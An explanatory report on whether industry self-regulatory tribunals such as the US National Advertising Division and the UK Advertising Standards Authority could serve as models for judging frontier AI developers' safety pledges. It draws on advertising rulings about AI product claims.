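# Industry self-regulatory tribunals as models for judging AI safety pledges

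## What is an industry tribunal, and what could one rule on in AI?

A self-regulatory tribunal is a body that an industry sets up or funds to rule on whether a particular member has broken the industry's own code of written rules. Such tribunals judge advertisements, newspaper stories, the promotion of medicines, the conduct of stockbrokers and doping in sport. Each ruling names a company, a rule and a set of facts.

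Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such tribunal, but they do have something that resembles a code. Since 2023 they have published safety pledges, which are voluntary public promises about how they will test, secure, release or report on their models. Some of these promises concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a critic alleges that a company has broken such a promise, there is no agreed body to decide whether it has.

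### Judging, auditing and setting standards

A standards body writes rules, which might specify how a developer should test whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its task ends when it publishes them. An auditor checks a company against existing rules and reports the findings, often to the company paying for the audit, but doesn't decide what happens next. An arbitrator decides disputes, but only between parties who have both agreed to submit them. A court doesn't need that agreement. It applies law, draws its power from the state, and can compel witnesses and seize assets.

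Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for biological risk before release, and a former employee says one model went out untested. A tribunal would take the promise itself as the rule, hear both sides, and decide whether the company broke it. The former employee would not need a contract with the company, only a right to complain under the tribunal's rules. A standards body, by contrast, could define what counts as a test, and an auditor could check the logs and report that the tests ran four days after release. An arbitrator could hear the case only if the company agreed, and a court would first ask whether the promise created any legal duty.

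One organisation can do several of these jobs. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers, writes conduct rules, examines its members and punishes them. Distinguishing between the jobs is still useful in AI, because some developers now invite outside reviewers to comment on their safety work, and a company can hire a reviewer without agreeing to let anybody rule against it.

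### Eight features to compare

Tribunals vary a great deal, and the differences that matter most come under eight heads:

- Code: what the rules cover, who wrote them, and how exact they are.
- Jurisdiction: which companies the tribunal can judge, and whether a company can escape by resigning or by never joining.
- Right to complain, which lawyers call standing: whether competitors, employees or members of the public can bring a complaint and have it decided, and whether the tribunal can open an own-initiative case without one.
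- Fact-finding: whether the panel can demand documents and question staff, or must work from what the two sides choose to hand over.
- Independence: who appoints and pays the panel, and how many of its members come from the industry.
- Sanctions: what follows an adverse ruling, from publication of the decision to a fine or expulsion.
- Appeal: who can reconsider the ruling, and on what grounds.
- Backstop: the public authority or law, if any, that can act when a company ignores the tribunal.

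A weakness in one part of a tribunal's design can undo a strength in another. Heavy fines give members of a voluntary tribunal a reason to leave, and the tribunal may then lose jurisdiction over them. Letting anyone complain achieves little if the panel cannot obtain the documents that would prove the complaint, and in AI the developer holds most of those documents.

The most important difference between types of tribunal is their backstop. A voluntary tribunal with no backstop relies on its members' agreement and their fear of bad publicity. It can be quick and cheap, and it works as long as members would rather comply than quit. A voluntary tribunal with referral relies on the same things, but if a company refuses to take part or obey, the tribunal passes the case to a public authority with legal powers. The authority may not act, but the possibility that it will gives the company a reason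 to cooperate.

A tribunal supervised under statute belongs to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry, in this case under a government agency. Thomas writes that statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight separate such a body from voluntary self-regulation. Because membership is mandatory, a firm cannot escape the SRO's rules by resigning unless it also leaves the business. FINRA, for example, can fine a broker, suspend it or bar it permanently, and the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then to a federal court.

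### What AI developers have promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul, are the nearest thing to a common code for frontier AI. On May 21, 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text has eight numbered paragraphs and is preserved in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its models, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy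 a model or system at all".

A tribunal using the Seoul text as its code could easily rule on only one commitment. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and anyone can check whether a company met that deadline. The other commitments depend on thresholds that each company sets for itself. The drafters said it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold, but they named nobody to assess it. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

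So the detail is in the safety frameworks, where each developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that developers might update the policies over time. Having a separate, changeable code for each developer would be awkward for a tribunal, because an industry code normally binds every member to the same words and no single member can rewrite it.

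Law has begun to cover some of what AI companies pledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. As a result, OpenAI now keeps two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May, covers its duties under Californian and European law, and the *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. Promises that go beyond the law are a natural subject for an industry tribunal, since a public authority may have no rule to enforce there.

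### Which promises could a panel judge?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, states, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report sets out the dangers of the company's current models and its reasons for going ahead with them. A panel could judge whether Anthropic kept that promise by checking the reports' publication dates. Anthropic's promise to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees would be nearly as easy to judge, though the panel would need someone inside the company to confirm the number.

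A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sounds even firmer. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability in cyberattack, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Whether work stopped and whether a written standard existed on a given day are questions of fact. Whether the clause applies is harder to judge, because OpenAI decides if a model is Critical by a holistic judgment of all the evidence, and no single test score settles it. A panel could make its own finding about the model, which would require rare expertise and access to the model, or it could ask only whether OpenAI reached its view honestly and on reasonable evidence. The second option is much easier. OpenAI undertakes to document the decisions and reasoning of the internal group that advises on these judgments, so a panel with the power to demand documents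 could review those records.

The clause became relevant in August 2026. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then under development, and that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later with strengthened protections. OpenAI was the only body responsible for deciding whether the duty to halt began on August 7 or September 1, and whether the stricter controls met the Critical standard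 that would allow work to continue. There may be good answers to both questions.

Anthropic's promise about changes to the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report is among the vaguer pledges. The company says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the level of risk. That wording alone doesn't define a strong attempt or a significant increase. OpenAI's central test for release, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is similarly vague. OpenAI publishes examples of the safeguards it has in mind, but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist.

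A tribunal could eventually judge a vaguely worded promise. Courts apply words like "reasonable" every day, relying on earlier cases that established what they mean. A tribunal could build up a similar record, or publish guidance before its first case. But it could not decide the clause as written and claim that the answer came from the text. In its first cases it would in effect be writing the standard, and the losing company would object to that.

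Other passages hardly count as promises. Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do at each level of danger, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, are public goals on which it will grade its own progress, not hard commitments. It does promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A panel ruling on that promise would need evidence about the competitors as well as about Anthropic.

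### Who decides now

Each company currently writes, interprets and revises its own pledges. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed several shortfalls, which it still lists on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ran out. Anthropic judged that this and the other lapses posed minimal risk, called the definition of the interval ambiguous, and lengthened it to six months. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company deserves credit for disclosing it, but Anthropic judged its own breach and then revised the rule it had broken.

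Under Anthropic's current policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the board approves changes in consultation with a separate trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The February 2026 rewrite removed the policy's central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic explained that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic staff member on the day of the change, pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and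 a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

If a company revised its pledge, a tribunal could judge the company's conduct by the version in force at the time. Anthropic's public change log would make that version easy to find. But a tribunal could not stop a company from weakening a pledge and immediately doing what the old version forbade.

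Both companies' procedures for alleged breaches are for staff. An Anthropic employee can report a suspected violation anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and keep its board informed. It may tell the public about a serious case, but does not promise to. OpenAI also lets any employee raise a concern and promises to investigate it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a narrow outside audit of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The audit does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

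An outsider with a complaint about an AI developer can write to the company or to a newspaper. Nearly all the leading American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates work on risk, but the Forum does not rule on its members' conduct. Anthropic argues in its own policy that third parties should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. It adds that, until governments arrange this, independent bodies might review those cases and enforce high standards by voluntary means.

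## How do advertising tribunals decide whether a claim is justified?

In the United States, a company that doubts a rival's advertisement can take it to the National Advertising Division (NAD). In Britain, anyone who doubts an advertisement can write to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The advertising industry pays for both bodies, and much of their work is asking companies to prove what they have told the public. The comparison with AI is imperfect because advertisements mostly state facts about a product, whereas a safety pledge promises future conduct. But advertisers, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about themselves.

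### A case at NAD

The American advertising industry founded NAD and an appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. Both are now units of BBB National Programs, an independent non-profit, and advertisers take part voluntarily. BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect in July 2025.

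NAD judges the truth and accuracy of national advertising, which includes product labels and company websites as well as television commercials. It does not deal with political advertising or questions of taste. It also turns away disputes that are already before a court, and claims so technical that it could not analyse them meaningfully. A case begins with a complaint, usually from a competitor, or with NAD's own monitoring. A challenger chooses one of three tracks:

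| Track | Suited to | Limit on each submission | Time to decision | Filing fee | Cases closed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Track SWIFT | One well-defined issue with simple evidence | 5 pages, 5 exhibits | 20 business days from the start | $12,000–$53,000 | 26 |
| Standard | Several claims about one product or product line | 20 pages, unlimited exhibits | 20 business days after the last meeting or submission | $8,000–$48,000 | 87 |
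| Complex | Many products, or heavy scientific evidence | 30 pages, unlimited exhibits | 30 business days after the last meeting or submission | $24,000–$79,000 | 6 |

The fee rises with the challenger's revenue, and NAD can waive it for hardship. A cheaper version of the fast track costs $11,200 to $14,000 and handles complaints that a disclosure is missing or too hard to see. These fees come from the July 2025 rules; the summary on BBB National Programs' filing page now lists fees about 5% higher.

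On the standard track, the advertiser has 15 business days to respond with its evidence. The challenger then has ten business days to reply, and the advertiser has another ten for a final response. NAD can meet each side during the following 15 business days, and it must decide within 20 business days of the last meeting. A case that uses all this time takes 14 weeks, or longer if NAD asks for more material.

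Advertisers often rely on research that they don't want a competitor to read. The National Advertising Division (NAD) lets an advertiser show trade secrets to it alone, provided the advertiser gives the challenger a summary of the methods, the results and its main arguments. The advertiser cannot withhold research on how consumers understood the advertisement from the challenger. NAD returns any evidence that the challenger will not let the advertiser see. Frontier AI developers would probably want a similar arrangement for their own secrets, since the test results that could settle a complaint might also reveal a weakness in a model.

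If NAD finds a claim misleading or unsupported, it recommends that the advertiser change or drop it. The advertiser has five business days to state whether it will comply or appeal, and NAD then publishes the decision with that statement attached. Summaries are free, but only subscribers can read the full decisions. Neither side may issue a press release about the ruling or use it in advertising.

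NAD closed 143 cases in 2025 and had 42 pending at the end of the year, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Twenty-four of the closed cases were checks on whether an advertiser had carried out an earlier ruling. Of the other 119, NAD closed 19 administratively and referred eight to government. In the remaining 92, the advertiser defended every challenged claim in six cases. NAD found that the advertiser should change or drop its claims in 58, and it upheld some claims but not others in 28. These figures are poor evidence of how honest advertising is in general, because a competitor that pays thousands of dollars to bring a case will choose claims that look weak.

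### Appeals to NARB

An advertiser that loses can appeal to NARB without permission, for a fee of $27,000 to $38,500. A challenger that loses needs permission from NARB's chair and must show a substantial likelihood that a panel would reach a different result. On the fast track, the challenger cannot appeal at all.

A standard panel has five members: three who work for advertisers, one who works for an advertising agency and one who represents the public. Three votes decide the case. The panel can hear new arguments but considers only the evidence that NAD had, and it does not have to defer to NAD's conclusions. If the advertiser has kept evidence confidential, the challenger must leave the room while the panel discusses it.

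So most of the people deciding an appeal work in the industry, but the rules exclude anyone who works for the advertiser's direct competitors. NARB has enough members to do this. BBB National Programs (2026) announced a pool of 93 for the year, with newcomers from Crayola, Kraft Heinz and the mattress company Saatva, any of whom could judge a dispute between telephone companies. Four advertising trade associations and BBB National Programs nominate the members, who serve two-year terms and can be reappointed twice. Even the five new public members work close to the industry, since they all come from university departments of advertising, journalism or communication.

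NARB panels decided eight appeals in 2025. The annual report's list of cases shows that they upheld NAD's decision in six, upheld it in part in one and overturned it in one, although a summary table in the same report lists all eight as upheld.

### Why the advertiser has to prove its claim

NAD uses the same central test as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the law against deceptive advertising. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (the evidence an advertiser must hold to support a factual claim) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. An advertiser that first tests a claim after a complaint arrives has broken this rule, even if the test supports the claim.

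The amount of evidence needed for a reasonable basis depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A claim that a supplement prevents heart disease therefore needs much stronger support than a claim that it tastes of oranges. If the advertisement mentions evidence, the advertiser must have at least that much, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For example, an advertiser that says two out of three doctors recommend its product needs a sound survey of doctors.

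The evidence also has to match the claim. In 2025 NAD asked the maker of an AI product to change a productivity claim because the supporting study had measured only how productive people felt.

In an American false-advertising lawsuit, a competitor ordinarily has to prove that the advertisement is false or misleading. At NAD, the challenger explains why the claim looks wrong, and the advertiser must then produce support for it. If the support is missing or weak, the claim fails, even though it might be true. This rule helps make up for NAD's inability to compel anyone to hand over documents, because an advertiser that withholds its evidence will probably lose.

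The same rule could work for some AI safety pledges. If a developer had promised pre-release testing, a tribunal could require dated test records and treat their absence as a breach. The tribunal would still need to judge whether the records were genuine and the tests adequate, and advertising practice is less helpful for those judgments.

### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

NAD has to decide what an advertisement claims before it can weigh the evidence. The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) describes the same order for the agency's lawyers, who first establish what an advertisement conveys to consumers and then whether that message is true and substantiated.

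If a company advertises that its detergent "removes twice as many stains" as a named competitor's, it is making an express claim, one stated in words, and needs a test comparing the two products. If a commercial instead shows two dirty shirts, one coming out grey from the competitor's wash and the other white from the company's, viewers may conclude that the company's detergent cleans better. That is an implied claim. The advertiser needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its advertisement, including those it did not intend. The National Advertising Division (NAD) can often identify an implied claim by looking at the advertisement as a whole, but the parties may also submit surveys of what consumers took it to mean.

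Puffery is exaggeration or opinion that consumers do not take seriously as a statement of fact. A promise of "the happiest laundry day ever" would be puffery, so the company would not have to prove it. The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) makes the same allowance. Advertisers often plead puffery when they have no evidence, so many disputes are about whether a claim is puffery or a statement of fact.

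Anheuser-Busch, which makes Bud Light, challenged Miller Lite's slogan "Light beer shouldn't taste like water. It should taste like beer" on the National Advertising Division's (NAD) fast track. Miller Lite's owner, Molson Coors, argued that the slogan was puffery and needed no proof. NAD disagreed and recommended that Molson Coors drop it. Molson Coors appealed to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), where a panel made the same recommendation in 2023. The panel reasoned that people can measure whether a beer tastes like water, so viewers might expect evidence behind the comparison with other light beers. Molson Coors could perhaps have defended the slogan with a well-designed taste test, but it had relied on the argument that it didn't need one. The company said it disagreed with the panel but would comply.

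A panel judging AI safety pledges would face a choice similar to the one over the beer slogan with some of the vaguer pledges. Before looking at any test results, it would have to decide whether OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is a commitment that calls for evidence or a statement of good intentions.

### What happens when an advertiser refuses

NAD can refer a case, usually to the FTC, but it cannot fine an advertiser or take an advertisement off the air. If an advertiser misses the deadline for its response, NAD issues a press release and a notice recording that the advertiser did not respond. After five more business days, NAD may send the file to the government and tell the press and the media that carried the advertisement. NAD also refers advertisers that decline to take part, reject a final ruling, or promise to comply and then do not.

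NAD made 12 referrals to government in 2025, four of them after compliance checks. One concerned Rascals, a diaper brand whose advertising Procter & Gamble had challenged. In April, NAD published a decision that Rascals should change or drop its claims. By November, after a compliance inquiry, NAD had referred the case.

A referral to the FTC does not make NAD's ruling a legal order. Under NAD's rules, an adverse decision is not a finding that the advertiser broke the law. The FTC has to investigate for itself, build its own record, and decide whether the case is worth its time. BBB National Programs tells advertisers that the FTC gives referrals priority treatment and that they can expect a call from one of its lawyers. This is NAD's own account of its main threat, and a call may lead to nothing. Still, an advertiser that walks away from NAD's private process, which can only recommend changes,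 draws the attention of an agency that can take it to court.

### The British system

In Britain, different bodies write the advertising rules and apply them. The industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961, and the ASA soon afterwards. CAP, whose members are trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and a sister committee writes the one for television and radio. ASA staff investigate complaints, and the ASA Council, which is also the organisation's board, decides whether an advertisement broke the code. About two-thirds of the Council's members come from outside the advertising industry, whereas four of the five members of a standard NARB panel come from inside it.

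The British test for factual claims is much like the American one. An advertiser must hold documentary evidence for any objective claim before publishing it, and the ASA can treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. Obvious exaggeration is allowed if it does not mislead. The codes also cover offence, harm to children and the promotion of restricted products.

In July 2025, the ASA banned an advertisement by the online pharmacy HealthExpress that showed part of an injection pen and offered 10% off a "once-a-week" treatment. British rules forbid advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and the ASA ruled that the advertisement promoted one. Its rulings that month established that an advertiser can break the rules without naming a drug. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* describes these rulings as precedents for the whole weight-loss injection market.

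The ASA handles far more cases than NAD and gives most of them much less attention. In 2025 it resolved over 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements. *2025 complaints and cases in context* shows that the ASA investigated about one case in eight, but only 383 of them formally. It upheld the complaint in 279 of those formal cases and rejected it in 30, and the other 74 ended without a ruling. The ASA also looks for problems itself, with a monitoring system that scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements during the year and used AI to flag possible breaches for staff to review.

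Either side can ask an Independent Reviewer to review a Council ruling, normally within 21 days. The applicant must show a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process, or produce relevant new evidence. The reviewer can send the case back with a recommendation, but the Council makes the final decision. This appeal is narrower than NARB's, where different people decide the case afresh, but it allows new evidence, which a NARB panel cannot consider.

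The ASA cannot fine advertisers. It publishes its rulings and lists on its website the advertisers that persistently ignore them. CAP can ask its members to refuse advertising space to an offender, or to withdraw privileges such as discounts on bulk mail. It can also require an advertiser to submit its posters for approval in advance, and ask search engines to remove paid advertisements. Most of these sanctions depend on other companies, because even an advertiser that ignores the ASA needs somebody to carry its advertisements.

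### Legal backstops in Britain

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the backstop for television and radio. Broadcasters' licences require them to follow ASA rulings, and Ofcom can fine a broadcaster that doesn't or, in extreme cases, revoke its licence. Broadcasters therefore have a strong reason to drop an advertisement the ASA has ruled against, even if the advertiser objects. This licence condition gives the ASA firmer backing than NAD has.

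For misleading advertisements elsewhere, the ASA can refer a company to Trading Standards, the local authority services that enforce consumer law. This works more like NAD's referrals to the FTC. If Trading Standards decides to act, it must show that the company broke the law, not just the advertising code. In specialised areas the ASA works with other public bodies, such as the Gambling Commission and the medicines regulator.

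The main consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025. They allow the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, to decide for itself whether a company has treated consumers unfairly and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the CMA had to go to court to establish unfair treatment. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) rewrote parts of its codes to match the Act, so an advertisement that breaks the rules on misleading claims may well expose the company to such a fine.

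The Act gave the ASA no new sanctions, and the CMA does not have to take up a case because the ASA has ruled on it. Trading Standards must still ask a court to impose a penalty. But ignoring a ruling is now riskier, at least for a company large enough to interest the CMA. The CMA's new powers could also reduce the ASA's role in the most serious cases, because the CMA can now act quickly without it.

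### Can an industry pay for its own judge?

The standard objection to both systems is that the industry pays for them. A tribunal that depends on companies for its income has a reason not to upset them, especially the largest, which contribute the most.

The standard reply is to separate the people who collect the money from the people who decide. In Britain, advertisers pay a voluntary levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space and airtime, and 0.2% on some direct mail. Two separate boards collect it so that the ASA does not know which companies have paid or how much, which makes it hard for a Council member to reward a generous contributor.

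NAD is less separate from its funders. Its filing fees come directly from the companies that bring cases, and supporters of BBB National Programs, known as National Partners, pay 20% less than other challengers. Challengers pay before the ruling and owe the same amount whether they win or lose, so no single decision earns NAD more money. But NAD collects more fees from companies that file often, and they might stop filing if they kept losing.

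The 2025 cases offer a rough check on whether NAD favours companies that fund the system. BBB National Programs' *National Partners* lists both Procter & Gamble and T-Mobile. NAD found the advertising fully substantiated in six cases that year, and Procter & Gamble won three of them, all against GuruNanda. This may reflect favouritism, but Procter & Gamble can also afford more product testing than most companies. T-Mobile won one case outright, but four others ended with findings that it should change or drop some or all of the claims, and NAD referred another to government. A single year's results can't rule out bias, but paying to support the system did not protect T-Mobile.

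Separating funding from decisions does not protect a tribunal from being underfunded. The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, wrote in the 2025 annual report that the industry, including the online platforms, could not take its stake in its own regulation for granted. The board that raises the levy is now looking for a funding model that will keep working as companies change how they buy advertising.

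## Can advertising review test AI companies' safety and capability claims?

Advertising tribunals can test what a company claims its AI product does today, and NAD, the American review body, has done so repeatedly since 2024. Neither NAD nor its British counterpart, the ASA, appears to have ruled on whether a frontier model is safe. The closest cases, involving Google and Microsoft, concerned what a product could do.

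In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to answer spoken questions and react to live video. *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, by the advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon, says Google had used still images and typed prompts, shortened the answers and cut the delays. NAD opened an inquiry into whether the video showed Gemini's real performance and speed. Google then removed the video from search results but left it beside a blog post explaining how the company had made it. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) says NAD closed the case without ruling on the claims.

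Microsoft's case, about the Copilot assistant in its Office programs, did end in a ruling. Most of the other cases concern phones, baby monitors and cameras that detect falls. NAD asked much the same questions in all of them, and it could ask those questions about a frontier model too.

### Does the feature exist today?

Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024 with a web page that listed AI features under the words "Available Now." It released those features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) explains that NAD judged the claim as of the date Apple first made it, so the later releases did not justify it. Apple had disclosed the delay in a footnote, but NAD found the footnote too inconspicuous and too far from the claim. Apple had also advertised new Siri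 abilities that it then postponed. It withdrew a video demonstrating them, and NAD did not rule on that part.

An advertisement can greatly overstate what a real feature does. Samsung advertised a refrigerator that "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners would "always know" what was inside. Mon writes that the system recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. Samsung agreed to change the wording.

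The ASA asks similar questions under its existing codes. In March 2026 it upheld 22 complaints about an online advertisement for a robot dog, according to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*. The voiceover promised a toy that walked around the house and sat on command "exactly like a real puppy". The ASA's advice on chatbots, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, discusses assistants that companies sell as office helpers, companions or therapists.

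### Does the study match the claim?

In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) faulted Microsoft for an AI productivity claim that rested on users' feelings. The company advertised that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" after successively longer periods with Copilot. Its evidence was a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about the product on a five-point scale. NAD reasoned that the exact percentages and time periods made the claim objective. It also suspected that people who knew Copilot's purpose would tend to report a benefit. The ruling is strict, since the advertisement did include the word "say". Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

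SafelyYou, which sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes, had far more data. It gave NAD an analysis of over 143,000 falls in nearly 500 homes over five years, along with peer-reviewed papers and economic models. The company advertised that its system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". But according to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an analysis by the law firm Kilpatrick, SafelyYou's studies showed only that homes using the system had better results, and its own report acknowledged that "no causal attribution" was possible. In August 2026 NAD recommended that SafelyYou drop or change the claim.

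NAD nevertheless accepted a narrower claim, that the system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%" in the homes that SafelyYou serves. Kilpatrick attributes the different result to that restriction, but the distinction is not very convincing. The restriction specifies where falls became less common without showing that the system caused the decline, yet the claim still uses the word "proven". A panel judging AI safety claims would face the same difficulty if a developer reported fewer harmful incidents after adding a safeguard.

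Dorel advertised that CryAssist, a system in its bassinets, could tell parents whether a crying baby might be sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. NAD looked for evidence about the training data, the model's performance on new data, and its performance inside the product on sale. According to Mon (2026), in *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*, CryAssist told cries apart with about 92% accuracy and remained that accurate once built into the bassinets. NAD found the claim supported. Checking the finished product would be especially useful for a frontier model, because a developer might test a model with one set of safeguards and sell it with another.

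### Does the number fit the words?

Horizon Brands advertised a baby monitor with "Laugh Detection" and "Cry Detection". Its internal tests showed average accuracy of about 89% for laughs and 78% for cries. NAD found the testing too limited and recommended that Horizon disclose the conditions the detector needed, such as having the baby in the frame. Another feature, which alerted parents when the baby crossed a virtual fence, was about 90% accurate, so it may well be useful but cannot guarantee safety. According to BBB National Programs (2025), NAD recommended that Horizon stop telling parents that the monitor could "ensure" a child's safety and let them "rest easy".

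Kami Vision advertised its fall-detection camera as having "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But 99% accuracy does not rule out false alerts. A camera that judged 1,000 movements a day and got 1% of them wrong would make ten mistakes a day, some of which could be false alerts. *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports that Kami dropped the claim during NAD's inquiry, so NAD never ruled on it.

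The National Advertising Division (NAD) let stand SafelyYou's claim to detect falls "with over 99% accuracy" but recommended that the company tell readers the figure came from a single study, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026).

A case about an air purifier may be the most useful for AI safety. SharkNinja advertised "Clean Air 100%", a phrase based on the reading on the machine's display. The June issue of *The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that 100% meant particles had fallen to the lowest level the sensor could detect. Consumers might reasonably think the air contained no pollutants, so NAD recommended a clear disclosure. A perfect score on a safety test has the same weakness, because there may be failures the test could not detect.

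### Three sentences a developer might publish

Suppose a frontier developer publishes the three sentences below. The percentage in the first comes from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or requests.

| Sentence | Is it advertising? | Present fact or promise? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 99% of dangerous requests", in an online advertisement | Yes | Present fact | Dated results for the version on sale, using requests like those real attackers make |
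| "Our safest model yet", in a launch post | Probably | Present fact, unless it is puffery | The same tests, run on the new model and on its predecessors |
| "We will test every new model for biological risk before release", in a safety framework | Doubtful | Promise | At publication, a workable plan; after a release, test records dated before it |

NAD could assess much of the benchmark claim. It prefers industry-standard tests but sometimes accepts a company's own tests when a technology is new. It would ask whether the developer had tested the version it was selling. It might also ask about the training data, as it did with Dorel, because a model trained on the benchmark's requests could score well without being good at recognising new ones. Even a sound result would not support the sentence as written, because people who want dangerous help rephrase their requests until something works,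 and a fixed list of requests does not test for that. NAD would probably recommend that the developer name the benchmark and limit the claim to it.

NAD's focus on ordinary customers would be a problem for judging safety claims, though. Microsoft did not disclose next to its claims that Copilot could summarise at most about 80,000 words and rewrite at most about 3,000. NAD excused the omission because Microsoft's internal records showed that few customers reached the limits. That reasoning is sensible for office software. But the worst harm from dangerous requests might come from a handful of users who try much harder than everyone else to defeat the safeguards, so their rarity would not justify omitting the safeguards' limits.

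The launch post would probably count as advertising. NAD's definition covers paid commercial messages that aim to sell something or persuade people of a company's value. In the Copilot case, NAD even applied it to technical support pages, because Microsoft sold Copilot licences on the same site.

It is less certain whether "our safest model yet" needs proof, since NAD has treated superlatives differently depending on their context. It accepted Samsung's "industry's smartest fridge" as a supported comparison because the refrigerator had unique features, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025). It rejected "smartest baby monitor" in September 2026 because the manufacturer, Nanit, could not show why its monitor was smarter than others, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division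 Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026). It ruled that Chase's "most rewarding card" was puffery on its own but needed support when Chase tied it to specific benefits, according to the January issue of Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). By that reasoning, "our safest model yet" might pass as a boast on its own but would need evidence if it appeared beside a chart of test results.

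A developer that calls a model its "safest" yet would hold the evidence for that claim, because it is comparing the model only with its own earlier ones. But "safest" is hard to define. A new model might refuse more dangerous requests than its predecessor and also give much better help with the few it fails to refuse. The developer could more easily defend "refuses more dangerous requests in our tests". It also could not rely on a technical report elsewhere on its website to correct a misleading headline. NAD did not accept Microsoft's support pages as adequate disclosure, partly because the claims did not link to them.

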